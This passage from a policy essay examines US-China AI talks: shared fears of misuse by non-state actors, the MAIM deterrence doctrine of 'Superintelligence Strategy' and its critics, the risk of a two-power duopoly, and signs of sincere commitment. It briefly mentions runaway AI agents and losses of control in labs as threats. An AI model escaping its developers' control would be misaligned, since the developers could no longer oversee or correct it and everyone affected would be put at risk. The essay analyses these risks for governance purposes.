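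Both countries also fear criminals and terrorists with capable models. In September, Bessent mentioned runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Cooperation is easier here because neither government gains if an extremist group gets help with a pathogen. They could exchange warnings about such groups without limiting their own training. The difficulty is open-weight models, which China wants to spread and many American officials consider dangerous. Before the September talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open and closed models.

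These shared fears are good reasons for hotlines, common tests and warnings about third parties, but they are not yet strong enough to make either government give up a lead. For a binding limit on training, both governments would have to see winning the race as less desirable. Another serious loss of control could change their view faster than negotiation could.

### Deterrence without a treaty

States may be able to restrain each other without signing anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger them all, so rivals have good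 reason to sabotage any project that seems close to building it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are already in it. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to open attacks on power supplies or data centres. To keep the stand-off stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. In the incentive model, this means that states rely on spying instead of inspections and on sabotage instead of sanctions.

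Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate against an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, against a nuclear-armed country, because of a research project it may have misunderstood.

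Jason Ross Arnold warned in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could misread their rivals' AI projects. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but these might not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms. A government could then miss the project that mattered or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence or exact red lines. Nuclear deterrence has worked without them, though it survived several false alarms partly by luck.

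Sabotage also works less well once training ends, because the developer can keep copies of the model's weights in several places, and bombing one data centre won't destroy them all.

MAIM may still explain why neither country has tried an all-out dash for superintelligence, if neither has. But it would not fully replace an agreement, because the two governments would still have to negotiate clear red lines and a view into each other's data centres. They would also need the incident channel even more, since an ordinary failure in a training run could look like sabotage.

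### Two governments deciding for everyone

An agreement between the United States and China would be quicker to reach than one among 193 states and would cover nearly all the labs that matter. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a good precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 had signed within months. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout for the rest of the world, which had hardly influenced the text. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere.

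The objection is that two powerful states may protect their own interests and harm other countries. They could set a training limit just above their own best models and refuse chips to anyone trying to catch up, such as France's Mistral AI. They could warn each other about a dangerous flaw in banking software but not tell Barbados, which might learn of it only when a thief exploited it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how far such an arrangement could go, since its Executive Council would have only two members.

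If the two governments restrain their own labs, their agreement makes other countries safer even though those countries had no vote, but if they mainly restrain everyone else, it protects a duopoly. An acceptable agreement would let other states join on equal terms, require the two governments to warn any country put at risk by an incident, and expire unless a wider group of states renewed it.

China says it wants every country included. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that the UN should have the central role. The American government has not linked the talks to global governance. If they succeed, China will need the UN less to influence American AI, and its commitment to including everyone will face a harder test than it has so far.

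### Signs that either side means it

Signing a vague promise costs nothing to a government that plans to break it. The steps worth watching are those that such a government would avoid:

- **Rules for the incident channel.** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who will staff it or what happens after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the November AI dialogue will discuss"), from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, asked for agreed definitions of serious risk, a list of what to report, deadlines, and consequences for failing to report. If both governments published such rules, outsiders could at least notice when one of them broke the rules.
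- **An embarrassing report.** One government tells the other about a loss of control in its own lab before journalists or spies find out.
- **The same duties at home.** Gilad Abiri suggests in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). If both countries wrote the same test into law, each could see whether the other enforced it.
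- **Power to stop a company.** No American official can now order a developer to halt a training run at home, so even a sincere president could not guarantee that the United States would obey a limit. Congress would have to create that power. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants it to go further and pause advanced AI development, but the White House opposes even a mandatory licence. Chinese officials already have more control over their companies, so in China the telling step would be to let foreigners check how they use it.
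- **A visit.** Each side lets the other's inspectors into one large data centre that the visitors have chosen.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish rules for the incident channel without giving up any chips or secrets. It would be much stronger evidence of willingness to comply if either government later held back a better model that one of its companies was ready to release, because of a promise to the other government.
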